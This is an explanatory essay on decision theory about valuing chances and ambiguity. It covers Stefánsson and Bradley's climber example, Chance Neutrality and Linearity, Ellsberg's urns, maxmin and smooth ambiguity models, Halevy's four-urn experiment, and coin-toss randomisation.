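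## The climber who wants some danger

Ruth cares about chances because she has two children to treat fairly, but Ann, an experienced mountaineer described by Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) in *How Valuable are Chances?*, cares about a chance that concerns only herself. She does not want to be injured or killed, so she turns down climbs that are too dangerous. But she sees little point in a climb with no danger, because confronting risk is part of what she values in climbing. The example is older than their paper; in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Bradley (2015) says he heard it from the economist Peter Wakker, who attributed it to Edi Karni.

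Suppose an injury is worth −90 to Ann, and coming home unhurt is worth 10 after a dangerous climb but only 2 after a safe one.

| Chance of injury | Value of coming home unhurt | Value of the climb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 2% | 10 | 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 |

The climber likes the middle climb best. If coming home unhurt were worth the same after every climb, each extra percentage point of danger would lower the value of climbing by the same amount, and the safest climb would always be best. Bradley points out that, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a chance of something bad must itself be bad, and equal increases in that chance must be equally bad.

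### Excitement, pride and courage

Stefánsson and Bradley think Ann values danger for itself. They accept that climbing also gives her excitement, pride and the respect of other climbers, but they think these matter to her because she already values danger. If she climbed only for excitement, an equally exciting simulated climb would be just as good, but she would value it far less than climbing a real mountain. She is proud of controlling her fear because she already thinks that facing real danger is worthwhile. She values other people's respect only if she thinks she deserves it, and they must share her view that danger is worth facing.

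A defender of the orthodox view could say instead that the climber values courage, which is not a feeling and which no simulator can supply. But facing danger is part of acting courageously, not a separate means to it, so anyone who wants to act courageously wants some danger to face. Stefánsson and Bradley make the same point about fairness, arguing that having a chance is part of being treated fairly.

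On this answer, Ann wants danger that she has chosen and can meet with skill, which is narrower than a taste for uncertainty. She would presumably get nothing from a 2% chance that a loose roof tile will hit her on the way to the shops.

We could also treat a dangerous summit and a safe one as different outcomes for her. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this saves the orthodox view only in form, because the description of the outcome now includes the chance. They prefer to give chances an explicit place in the theory.

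### Desires about chances

They start from Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent has a credence (a degree of belief) P(A) and a desirability V(A) for each proposition A. Most propositions can be true in several ways. The desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of these ways, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

V(A) = Σ V(Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ | A),

where the Aᵢ are mutually exclusive and cover every way for A to be true. Suppose Ann would rate a visit from her brother at 6 if he stayed one night and at 1 if he stayed a week. If she is 80% confident that a visit would last one night, the news that he is coming has a desirability of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. A proposition that is certain to be true, such as "he will come or he won't", has a desirability of zero, because it is no news at all.

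Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about objective chances, which are probabilities that are features of the world rather than of anyone's opinion. Each possibility in their theory pairs a complete course of events with a complete assignment of chances. "Ann comes home unhurt" and "Ann comes home unhurt from a climb with a 2% chance of injury" are therefore different propositions, and Ann may desire one more than the other. A lottery L is also a proposition, namely that outcome A₁ has chance x₁, outcome A₂ has chance x₂, and so on.

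They can now state three theses about a rational agent.

- Chance Neutrality: V(L and Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ). Once the agent knows what happened, it does not matter how likely it was.
- The Principal Principle: P(Aᵢ | L) = xᵢ. An agent who knows the chance of something should believe in it to that degree. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the principle in 1980.
- Linearity: V(L) = Σ xᵢ · V(Aᵢ). A lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes.

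Ann violates Chance Neutrality because coming home unhurt is worth 2 to her after one climb and 10 after another. Stefánsson and Bradley think many other people do too. For example, someone with a fatal disease may find it worse to learn that the disease strikes only one person in a billion.

That example needs care, because news can be harder to accept without being worse. A disease's rarity is also evidence about other things, such as whether a treatment exists. To exclude such evidence, they give a second version of the thesis that applies only to complete descriptions of what happens, which already include anything the chances could be evidence of.

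### From neutrality to the plain average

Stefánsson and Bradley prove that Chance Neutrality and the Principal Principle together imply Linearity. A lottery can be true in several ways, one for each outcome it may bring, so Jeffrey's rule gives

V(L) = Σ V(L and Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ | L).

The Principal Principle lets us replace each P(Aᵢ | L) with the chance xᵢ, and Chance Neutrality lets us replace each V(L and Aᵢ) with V(Aᵢ). The result is Σ xᵢ · V(Aᵢ), which is Linearity. The proof also works for complete descriptions of what happens.

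The Principal Principle needs an exception for people who know more than the chances. If a perfectly reliable oracle says a fair coin will land tails, you should be certain of tails. Linearity then needs the same exception, which seems right, because someone who knows a ticket has lost shouldn't value it at the average of its prizes.

So if rationality requires the Principal Principle and Chance Neutrality, it also requires Linearity. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity, and conclude that it does not require Chance Neutrality.

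Stefánsson and Bradley defend the Principal Principle by arguing that people who ignore it choose badly by their own standards. Suppose someone cares only about winning $100 and knows that one lottery gives a 30% chance of it and another a 20% chance. If they are nevertheless more confident of winning the second, they will choose it and reduce their chance of getting the only thing they want. Stefánsson and Bradley do not appeal to long-run losses, because such a person is certain to do worse only over infinitely many lotteries, and many choices come only once.

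One objection to Linearity is that it makes people neutral about risk when the prizes are measured in desirability. Stefánsson (2017) points out in *Gambling with Death* that, under Linearity, reducing a chance of death from 1% to zero must be worth exactly as much as reducing it from 50% to 49%.

Linearity also means that a person can be cautious about money only because each extra dollar matters less to them, which is the assumption behind Rabin's theorem. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss between losing $10 and winning $11 however rich they were, and never values an extra dollar more than the one before. The eleventh dollar they could win must then be worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth-to-last dollar they own. They would also refuse the toss if they were $21 richer, so the 32nd dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much as the eleventh. By the 200th dollar, the value is at most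 (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, of that tenth-to-last dollar's. The value of each extra dollar keeps shrinking so fast that even an unlimited prize adds only a finite amount of utility, and this person must refuse any coin toss that risks $145, whatever the prize.

Few people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, but Stefánsson and Bradley's argument requires only that someone could do so and still accept some of the large bets, without being irrational.

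The theorem alone does not show that rational people may violate Chance Neutrality. Someone who finds Chance Neutrality obvious can instead conclude that rationality requires Linearity. Buchak's followers can reject Jeffrey's averaging rule, which the proof also uses. Bob, for example, satisfies Chance Neutrality because he cares only about what he ends up with. He can match his beliefs to the chances and still violate Linearity, because he does not take a plain average. Stefánsson and Bradley reject the plain average only for chances and keep it for the agent's own uncertainty. Anyone who rejects it for both can accept their case against Linearity without giving up Chance Neutrality. The best reason to think that rational people may violate Chance Neutrality is therefore Ann's example.

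### What happens to independence

Linearity implies the independence axiom but does not follow from it, so the argument against Linearity does not refute the axiom. Suppose there is only one prize, worth 1, and an agent values a chance x of winning it at √x. A 25% chance is worth half as much as the prize. The agent still ranks a higher chance above a lower one, just as an expected utility maximiser would, and satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But the agent rejects the claim that a chance's value is proportional to its size. Valuing chances this way affects the agent's choices only when the agent is unsure what the chances are, as in Ellsberg's bets on urns.

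Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances of many goods have this kind of diminishing value, which would explain Ruth's coin toss. If a half-chance of the egg is worth 0.71 to each child, the toss is worth 1.41 in total, while giving the egg to one child outright is worth 1.

Ann's preferences do conflict with independence if we keep the reduction assumption. Under that assumption, a climb with a 2% chance of injury is the same as a draw that gives her the safe climb with probability 0.9 and the 20% climb with probability 0.1. She prefers the 2% climb to both of those climbs, so she also violates betweenness. She could reply that a draw at the bottom of the mountain doesn't replace danger on the way up, since nine times out of ten she would be left with a climb she finds pointless. She would then be rejecting reduction, and her preferences could satisfy independence at each stage.

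If the climber does violate independence, the arguments about two-stage choices have less force against her than against Vera. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that when attitudes to prospects are ends in their own right, such arguments cannot show that the resulting behaviour is irrational. An agent who pays to keep a particular chance may be getting something it wants.

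### Splitting the value of a prospect

Ann's climb has value because of where it may lead and because of the danger itself. Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen (2021), in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects*, show that Stefánsson and Bradley's theory always allows this division. If an agent obeys the Principal Principle, the value of any lottery is

V(L) = Σ xᵢ · V(Aᵢ) + Σ xᵢ · [V(L and Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)].

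The first sum is the lottery's instrumental value, which comes from the outcomes it may bring. The second is its intrinsic value, I(L), which comes from the chances it gives those outcomes. The term in square brackets measures how much better or worse an outcome is because it came from this lottery. Under Chance Neutrality, every such term is zero.

The terms can also cancel when none of them is zero. Suppose a player has a 10% chance of winning. Winning against those odds is 9 units better to her than winning would otherwise be, but losing is 1 unit worse because it was so likely. The intrinsic value of the lottery is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. She therefore values the ticket at the probability-weighted average of its prizes, even though the odds matter to her whether she wins or loses. So we cannot infer Chance Neutrality from someone's linear valuations.

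Jeffrey's theory usually allows several combinations of credences and desirabilities to fit the same preferences, so the split could depend on which combination we use to represent the agent. Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen prove that if two of these combinations both obey the Principal Principle, they agree on whether a lottery's intrinsic value is positive, negative or zero, except when the agent does not care about winning or losing the lottery.

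### Why the intrinsic values sum to zero

Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen also found a restriction on how an agent can distribute intrinsic value. Take a set of prospects L₁ to Lₘ that covers every possibility, so that the agent is certain to face exactly one of them. Then

Σ P(Lⱼ) · I(Lⱼ) = 0.

We can derive this by averaging twice. The credence-weighted average of the prospects' total values equals the desirability of the proposition that one of these prospects is true. That proposition is certain, so its desirability is zero, and so is the average.

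When we average only the instrumental values, the weight each outcome receives across all the prospects is, by the Principal Principle, the agent's credence in that outcome. The result is therefore the average desirability of everything that might happen, which is zero. Since the total values also average to zero, the intrinsic values must too.

Suppose a guide will lead Ann up either a ridge, with a 2% chance of injury, or a gully, with no danger. Her credence is 0.25 in the ridge and 0.75 in the gully. If the ridge has an intrinsic value of 3, it contributes 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to the sum. The gully must contribute −0.75 to bring the sum to zero, so its intrinsic value is −0.75 / 0.75 = −1. Adding suitable instrumental values gives the following.

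| | Ridge | Gully | Average, weighted by credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental value | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intrinsic value | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Total value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Ann prefers the ridge, even though the gully has better prospects for her health. If she came to think the two routes were equally likely, their intrinsic values would have to be equal and opposite, at about 2 and −2. The gully's intrinsic value would then fall, although neither the gully nor her taste for danger had changed.

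An agent therefore cannot place a positive intrinsic value on every prospect it might face. Suppose Felix is certain that he will gamble tomorrow but does not know which gamble he will face. If every gamble has the same intrinsic value for him, that value must be zero, however much he loves gambling. He can give all gambles a positive intrinsic value only if he thinks he might face a sure thing instead, and the sure thing must then have a negative intrinsic value.

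Part of the explanation is that Jeffrey sets the zero of desirability at what the agent already expects. Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be compared with that expectation, and a feature that every possibility shares is not news. For the same reason, nobody can find every possible weather forecast better than expected. Ann can still prefer danger to safety, and Felix can still prefer any gamble to any sure thing. But valuing uncertainty has to mean preferring it to something else, and the size of its intrinsic value depends partly on what else the agent expects.

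The restriction also shows that the split is less clean than its name suggests. The instrumental value of the ridge depends on V(unhurt), the desirability of coming home unhurt, which is an average over the routes Ann might have taken and so includes some of her taste for danger.

### Adding a value for risk

The philosopher Paul Weirich has proposed a similar sum without Jeffrey's framework. In *Rational responses to risks* (2020), he distinguishes a chance of a bad event from the volatility of an act's possible outcomes. According to the mean-risk principle in *Evaluation of an Act*, an act's utility is its expected utility ignoring the act's risk, plus the intrinsic utility of that risk. We can add the two because each is an evaluation of one thing in isolation, so neither depends on the other.

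Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen derive their sum from Jeffrey's averaging rule, whereas Weirich has to justify adding the two parts. But Weirich's intrinsic utilities do not have to balance. An agent can dislike the risk of every available act, because the agent evaluates each risk in isolation instead of comparing it with what they expected. This is closer to what most people mean when they say they dislike uncertainty.

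A critic might object that Weirich counts risk twice, once in the probabilities and again as something bad in itself. *Risk as a Consequence* (Weirich 2016) argues that whether an option's risk belongs among its consequences depends on the kind of evaluation. We should include the risk if we evaluate the option from the agent's point of view in the world the option produces, because the agent cares about the risk there.

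The principle's plausibility depends on how the utility of risk varies from one act to another, which the principle does not specify. Subtracting the same amount of utility from every gamble produces Greta's preferences, which violate stochastic dominance. If the amount shrinks as the prizes get closer together, the result can be Vera's preferences instead.

### Is caution a desire?

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, think Buchak gives the wrong account of these choices. Buchak holds that a risk function represents neither a belief nor a desire. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and we try to make the world fit our desires, but in her view a risk function describes how someone arranges the pursuit of their aims.

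Stefánsson and Bradley answer that cautious people do try to make the world fit their caution. Someone who values every dollar equally but prefers a sure $5 to a gamble worth $5 on average would rather the world contained the sure $5. Such a person refuses bets and hedges the risks they already have. Stefánsson and Bradley regard this caution as a desire about how chances are distributed.

But such a desire may still be instrumental. A commuter who wants to catch the 8:15 also tries to make the world fit that desire, but wants to catch the train only to get to work. Similarly, Bob may want a hedged bet only because of the way he has chosen to pursue money.

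We can tell which account fits a person by asking how they value the result once they know it. After winning $100 on a coin toss, Bob does not think it is worth less than $100 he was certain to get. Ann thinks coming home unhurt is worth more after a dangerous climb than after a safe one. Buchak's account fits Bob, and Stefánsson and Bradley's fits Ann.

We cannot tell from the formulas alone which account is right for a given person. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) explains that we can apply the same adjustment for risk to the probabilities, as Buchak does, or to the utilities, as in the redescribed version of Vera's rule.

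Treating caution as a desire has an advantage when several goods are involved. As *What Is Risk Aversion?* points out, there is no reason to expect someone to have the same attitude to financial risks as to health risks. A professional gambler may be risk-neutral in the casino but extremely cautious about illness. Buchak's theory, by contrast, gives each person a single risk function for all goods.

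### Whether there are chances to desire

Ann's desire makes sense only if there is such a thing as the chance of an injury. Many well-known defenders of subjective probability denied that such chances exist and thought that all probabilities were degrees of belief. Bradley replies that the theory of rational choice does not depend on this metaphysical view. To describe what people do, we need only assume that some of them believe in chances, and they clearly do.

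This can explain Ann's behaviour, but it doesn't show that she gets what she wants. Suppose the laws of nature had already settled that no rock would fall today. On many views, the chance of a rockfall was then zero throughout the climb, even though Ann was unsure whether a rock would fall. If learning this in the evening would make her think the climb had been pointless, she wanted a real chance of a rockfall. If she would still be satisfied, she wanted to act well while not knowing what would happen, and a theory of desires about objective chances misdescribes that desire.

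Awareness of danger seems to matter to courage, since a climber who doesn't know that a slope is unstable is not brave to cross it. It may matter less to other attitudes. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, considers Beth, who has a heart condition that severe stress could make fatal. She never learns of it, never suffers such stress, and lives a normal life. Anyone who thinks the condition was bad for her must count the chance itself as bad, because she felt no fear and suffered no physical harm.

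A related difficulty is that, on some views, chances are just patterns in what happens, such as how often climbers have fallen from a route. A complete description of what happens then already includes the chances, so nobody can violate the second version of Chance Neutrality, which applies to complete descriptions. Ann would care about a pattern of events, which the orthodox view allows. Stefánsson and Bradley designed their theory to be neutral between accounts of chance, but this second version rules out some preferences only if the same events could have had different chances.

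### What the theory rules out

Stefánsson and Bradley do not require desires about chances to follow any particular curve. Each increase in a chance may be worth less than the one before, or more, or first one and then the other. Choices between simple lotteries do not determine the curve. In the Tversky and Kahneman data that Stefánsson and Bradley cite, the median subject valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78. These figures give the rate at which people exchange chances for money. We can fit them with a straight line for money and a curve for chances, or with two differently shaped curves.

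When the chances are known, the theory permits almost any preference. A prize's desirability may depend on the lottery it came from, so the theory even allows someone to prefer a 10% chance of a bicycle to a 90% chance. Stefánsson and Bradley can call that preference irrational in someone who cares only about the bicycle. But we can't tell from their formal theory who that is, so we still need some way of finding out what people want.

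The theory still rules out some preferences. Rejected options are not part of its outcomes, so it cannot be used to justify Maurice's cyclic preferences. It also limits how people can value an option when they do not know the chances. Suppose the guide has already chosen between the safe climb, worth 2 to Ann, and a climb with a 20% chance of injury, worth −10. Ann does not know which he chose, but is 90% confident that it is the safe one. By Jeffrey's rule, going up is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8 to her. Ann can want danger, but her ignorance of which climb she is on cannot make going up worth more than the safe climb, even though her credence in being injured is 2%, the same as on her favourite climb.

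## Bets on urns of unknown composition

Ann did not know which climb her guide had chosen, but she could say how confident she was in each possibility. People often have too little evidence to do even that. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets that suggest people dislike it.

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Mira chooses first between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

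| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg expected many people to choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, and experiments have repeatedly found this pattern since. Mira makes the same choices, each time taking the bet whose chance of winning she knows.

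No single assignment of probabilities fits her choices. If she prefers red to black, she must think red more probable than black. But if she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then P(black) + P(yellow) must be greater than P(red) + P(yellow), so black must be more probable than red.

### States, acts and the sure-thing principle

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only known probabilities, so it does not apply to the urn. Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. His agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Here the states are the three colours the drawn ball could be. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences between acts satisfy his axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility, with a utility function and a single probability function that are both derived from the agent's preferences. An agent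 who would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize counts as thinking red more probable.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two acts have the same outcomes when an event does not occur, the preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when it does. In each of Mira's choices, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, nothing in the first choice and $100 in the second. This change should not affect whether she prefers the bet that wins on red or the one that wins on black. Tickets 12–100 played the same role in the Allais choices.

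Vera's rule leads to the same contradiction. It passes probabilities through an increasing function r, so anyone who follows it prefers a bet on red to a bet on black only if they think red is more probable. Besides replacing the plain average, a theory that fits Mira's preferences must either drop the assumption that she has a precise probability for each colour or change the description of what she can win.

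### Judging each bet by its worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that an agent may have a whole set C of probability functions. The agent calculates a bet's expected utility under each of them and judges the bet by the lowest result:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over all P in C.

This is called maxmin expected utility because the agent chooses the bet with the highest minimum expected utility. Suppose $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0. In Mira's set, the chance of red is always 1/3, the chance of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow makes up the rest.

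- Red is worth 1/3 under every probability function in the set.
- Black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls.
- "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls.
- "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 under every function in the set.

She therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices. She uses a different worst case for each bet, so no single probability function can describe her choices.

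The theory keeps a weaker axiom called certainty independence. To state it, we let acts pay out lottery tickets as well as money, so that an even mixture of two acts works like tossing a coin after the draw to decide which act pays. Certainty independence requires that the ranking of two acts not change when we mix both, in the same proportion, with a third act that pays the same in every state. Mixing evenly with a sure $100 raises the value of the bet on red from 1/3 to 2/3 and the value of the bet on black from 0 to 1/2, so red still ranks higher. As Akita and Nakamura (2025) explain in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, mixing with a constant act provides no hedge because it leaves the pattern of good and bad states unchanged.

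Mixing one uncertain bet with another can provide a hedge. Bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 to Mira. An even mixture of the two gives her a one-half chance of winning if any of the 60 balls that are not red is drawn, so it is worth 1/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Independence would require the mixture to be worth 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead assume that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Independence still holds in full for lotteries with known probabilities, so a maxmin agent does not make the Allais choices.

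The set C can be hard to interpret. If Mira allowed the chance of black to vary only between 1/4 and 5/12, she would still make the same choices. A large set could mean that she knows very little, or that she is very cautious about what she does not know.

### Averaging over possible urns

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji separated the two in 2005. In their smooth ambiguity model, the agent has a degree of confidence μ(π) in each hypothesis π about the true probabilities, and values an act at

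V(f) = Σ μ(π) · φ(E_π[u(f)]).

The inner term is the act's expected utility if π is true, and φ represents the agent's attitude to ambiguity. If the graph of φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected utility. If it bends downward, as a square root does, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility depends heavily on which hypothesis is true.

Bradley uses a smaller urn that contains one red ball and two others, which may both be black, both be yellow, or be one of each. Suppose Mira thinks these three possibilities are equally likely, and let φ be the square root function.

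| Bet | Chance if two black | Chance if one of each | Chance if two yellow | Value | Equally good known chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 33% |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.465 | 22% |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.798 | 64% |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 | 67% |

Again she makes both of Ellsberg's choices, but she gives black some value, because she considers every possible urn and not just the worst.

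This model keeps independence for lotteries with known probabilities and, in the form of Savage's sure-thing principle, for bets on which hypothesis is true. Both can fail for a bet like black, which combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Certainty independence can fail too. To Mira, black is as good as a known 22% chance of $100. Mixing each evenly with a sure $100 raises the known chance to 61% but makes black as good as a known 66% chance, because the unknown part bothers her less once she is guaranteed at least a 50% chance of winning.

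### Less value for each extra chance

Bradley uses the same formula but reads it differently. On his account, Mira is an ordinary expected utility maximiser in Savage's sense, and the outcomes of her bets are chances of winning $100. If U(x) is the value to her of a chance x, and the three urns are equally likely, then her choice of red over black means that

U(1/3) > [U(2/3) + U(1/3) + U(0)] / 3,

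and her choice of "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means that

U(2/3) > [U(1/3) + U(2/3) + U(1)] / 3.

The first inequality simplifies to 2U(1/3) > U(2/3) + U(0), and the second to 2U(2/3) > U(1/3) + U(1). Together they mean each additional third of a chance is worth less to her than the one before. With the square root, the three steps are worth 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18. A bet on black may give her a 2/3 chance of winning or no chance, and the possible gain over a 1/3 chance does not make up for the possible loss.

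This avoids the conflict with the sure-thing principle by redescribing the outcomes. If Mira bets on red and loses, she at least had one chance in three of winning, whereas if she bets on black and loses, she may have had no chance, because the urn may contain no black balls. The two bets therefore no longer have the same outcome when the ball is yellow, and the principle does not apply. Redescribing the outcomes this way requires giving up Chance Neutrality, which Ann also violates. Bradley chooses to deny that the value of a chance is proportional to its size, and he sees the alternatives as rejecting Savage's theory or calling Ellsberg's choices irrational.

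The account is easier to accept for Ann and Ruth, who have reasons to care about the chances themselves, than for Mira, who wants $100. It is less clear what Mira gains from a chance at the money if she doesn't win it.

### What Mira dislikes

Ellsberg thought that people dislike poor evidence about probabilities, and Klibanoff and his co-authors seem to understand φ in terms of this dislike. The maxmin rule describes someone who guards against the worst case. On Bradley's account, Mira dislikes uncertainty about her chances because she would gain less from a good surprise than she would lose from a bad one.

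Bets that can only lose money help to separate these accounts. Suppose Mira must choose between losing $100 if the ball is red and losing $100 if it is black. The evidence about the urn is as poor as before, so someone who dislikes poor evidence should again choose red. Under the maxmin rule she would also choose red, because the chance of losing is 1/3, compared with 2/3 in the worst case for black. Bradley cites three experiments in which people avoided ambiguity when they could gain money but sought it when they could lose money, though he acknowledges that the data are fairly sparse.

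His theory can accommodate the reversal, since people may value chances of losses along a different curve from chances of gains. Many people also take risks to avoid losing money. But the theory does not predict which way the curve for losses bends, so the experiments are clearer evidence against the other explanations than for his.

The economist Larry Epstein raised a different problem for the smooth model. Suppose a draw from a second urn determines the contents of the small one. The second urn also has one red ball and two that are black or yellow. A red draw adds one black and one yellow ball to the red ball already in the small urn, a black draw adds two black balls, and a yellow draw adds two yellow balls. Mira can now bet on the contents of the small urn. The probability of one black and one yellow ball is known to be 1/3, but the probability of two black balls is unknown. If she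 dislikes poor evidence, she should treat these bets like Ellsberg's. But the smooth model applies Savage's theory to bets on the contents, so it rules out Ellsberg's pattern of choices.

Klibanoff and his co-authors replied that we must include the possible contents of both urns, and that the model then predicts the usual pattern. Bradley is unconvinced, because he thinks people should not avoid ambiguity here: they are betting on what the chances are, and their choice does not affect those chances. That seems right if the small urn is already full. But if the draw from the second urn is still to come, a bet on two black balls gives Mira an unknown chance of winning, as Ellsberg's bet on black does, so by Bradley's own account she should avoid it.

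### Halevy's four urns

Mira's choices might also come from difficulty with two-stage probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns, each holding ten balls that were red or black. Subjects chose which colour to bet on for each urn, so they had no reason to worry that the experimenter had rigged it against a particular colour. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a randomly generated offer was above that price, they sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise they played it. In the first round, 104 subjects could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in the second, 38 others could win 20.

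| Contents of the urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| A random ticket sets the number of red balls, from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| A random ticket makes the balls all red or all black | $0.95 | $7.74 |

The three urns other than the unknown one each give an overall 50% chance of winning, so anyone who combines the two stages correctly should price them equally. Only 23 of the 142 subjects did, and 22 of them gave the unknown urn the same price too. Of the other 119, only 6 priced the unknown urn the same as the five–five urn. Of the 22 subjects who priced all four urns equally, 17 simply named half the prize, but without them there is still an association between pricing the three urns equally and pricing the unknown urn the same as the five–five urn.

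The averages hide two patterns of equal size. Halevy classified 58 subjects as fitting Uzi Segal's 1987 theory, in which people treat an unknown urn as a two-stage lottery and apply a rank-dependent rule at each stage. With a prize of $1 and utility equal to money, Vera would value both the five–five urn and the all-or-nothing urn at 25 cents, but the urn with eleven possible tickets at only 17 cents. If she thought the unknown urn was like that one, she would avoid it too.

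Another 58 subjects fitted a version of the smooth model in which φ also applies to known two-stage chances. If φ is the square root, the five–five urn is as good as a known 50% chance, the eleven-ticket urn as good as 42%, and the all-or-nothing urn as good as 25%. Of the rest, 25 fitted expected utility and only one fitted the standard maxmin theory, in which people avoid the unknown urn but price the other three equally. Halevy could classify 47 of the subjects only by allowing for errors in pricing, so the equal split is approximate.

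These results are a problem for Bradley. The subjects set their prices before the tickets were drawn, so they had a known 50% chance of winning with three of the urns. Bradley regards failing to combine known chances as plainly irrational. If people avoid unknown urns because of the same failure, their choices do not show that they value chances in the way he describes.

Later experiments found a looser connection between attitudes to ambiguity and the ability to combine two-stage chances. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk*, most subjects who were neutral about ambiguity failed to combine such chances. Almost a quarter of all subjects who did combine them were not neutral about ambiguity, and all of these came from the more quantitatively skilled part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most subjects combined known chances correctly when the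 numbers were simple enough, and that attitudes to ambiguity were more closely related to how people treated a second layer of uncertainty when that layer was subjective. Confusion about arithmetic therefore explains some of the aversion to ambiguity, but probably not all of it.

### Tossing a coin to choose the colour

Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that people can remove the ambiguity themselves. Mira can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the proportion of black to yellow, her chance of winning is half of 60/90, or 1/3. The bet on red offers the same chance, so she has no reason to prefer it to this plan.

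Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, used a version in which tossing a coin is strictly better than betting on white. One urn contains 49 white and 51 red balls, and another contains 100 green or yellow balls in an unknown proportion. A bet on white wins with probability 49%, while tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins with probability 50%.

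Kuzmics and colleagues list reasons why people might still bet on white. They may not think of tossing a coin, may not follow the reasoning, or may not have a coin. They may also be unable to stick to the coin's result. After it lands heads, they hold a bet on green with an unknown chance of winning and, like Ruth's losing child, would rather toss again.

The timing of the toss can also matter. Akita and Nakamura distinguish tossing a coin before the uncertainty resolves from tossing it afterwards. If the coin decides between black and yellow after the draw, Mira has a 1/2 chance of winning if the ball is not red, and the mixture is worth 1/3 under the maxmin rule. If it decides before the draw, she already holds a bet on either black or yellow when the ball is drawn. In their theory, she averages the values of those two bets, which are both 0 if her set C stays fixed. But whatever the urn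 contains, her overall chance of winning is 1/3 in both cases, so she can prefer the later toss only if she rejects the reduction assumption.

Akita and Nakamura suggest that people may even dislike an early toss, because it gives them more unknowns to think about. In their model, an agent can make an effort to narrow the set of probabilities before evaluating the options. Suppose someone knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing, and the lowest chance she allows for a warm day in either city is at first 20%. Thinking about one city raises its lowest chance to 40%, but the effort is as bad for her as losing a 10% chance of the prize. If she values a bet at its lowest chance of winning, a bet on either city is then worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If a coin will first decide which bet she gets, the value falls to 0.2, whether she thinks about one city, (0.4 + 0.2)/2 − 0.1, or both, 0.4 − 0.2.

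The same idea explains choices that most other theories of ambiguity rule out. In an example from Mark Machina, an urn has 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Purple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $100 | $200 | $100 | $0 |
| Second | $100 | $100 | $200 | $0 |

An experiment found that people tend to prefer the second bet, which depends on only one unknown proportion, to the first, which depends on two. If the set C includes every possible proportion and utility equals money, the maxmin rule still values both bets at $50.

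Kuzmics and colleagues used Raiffa's coin to test whether people still avoid ambiguity after reflection. Each subject made one choice, and some first watched short videos. One video explained that betting by coin toss gives a 50% chance of winning whichever colour is drawn from the unknown urn. The other pointed out that nobody can state the chance of winning once the coin has landed. For some groups, the experimenters offered to toss the coin themselves after the draw and bet accordingly.

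| Videos | Chose white, no coin on offer | Chose white, coin on offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% (26 of 58) | 37% (20 of 54) |
| First only | 27% (12 of 44) | 29% (14 of 48) |
| Both | 58% (35 of 60) | 23% (13 of 56) |

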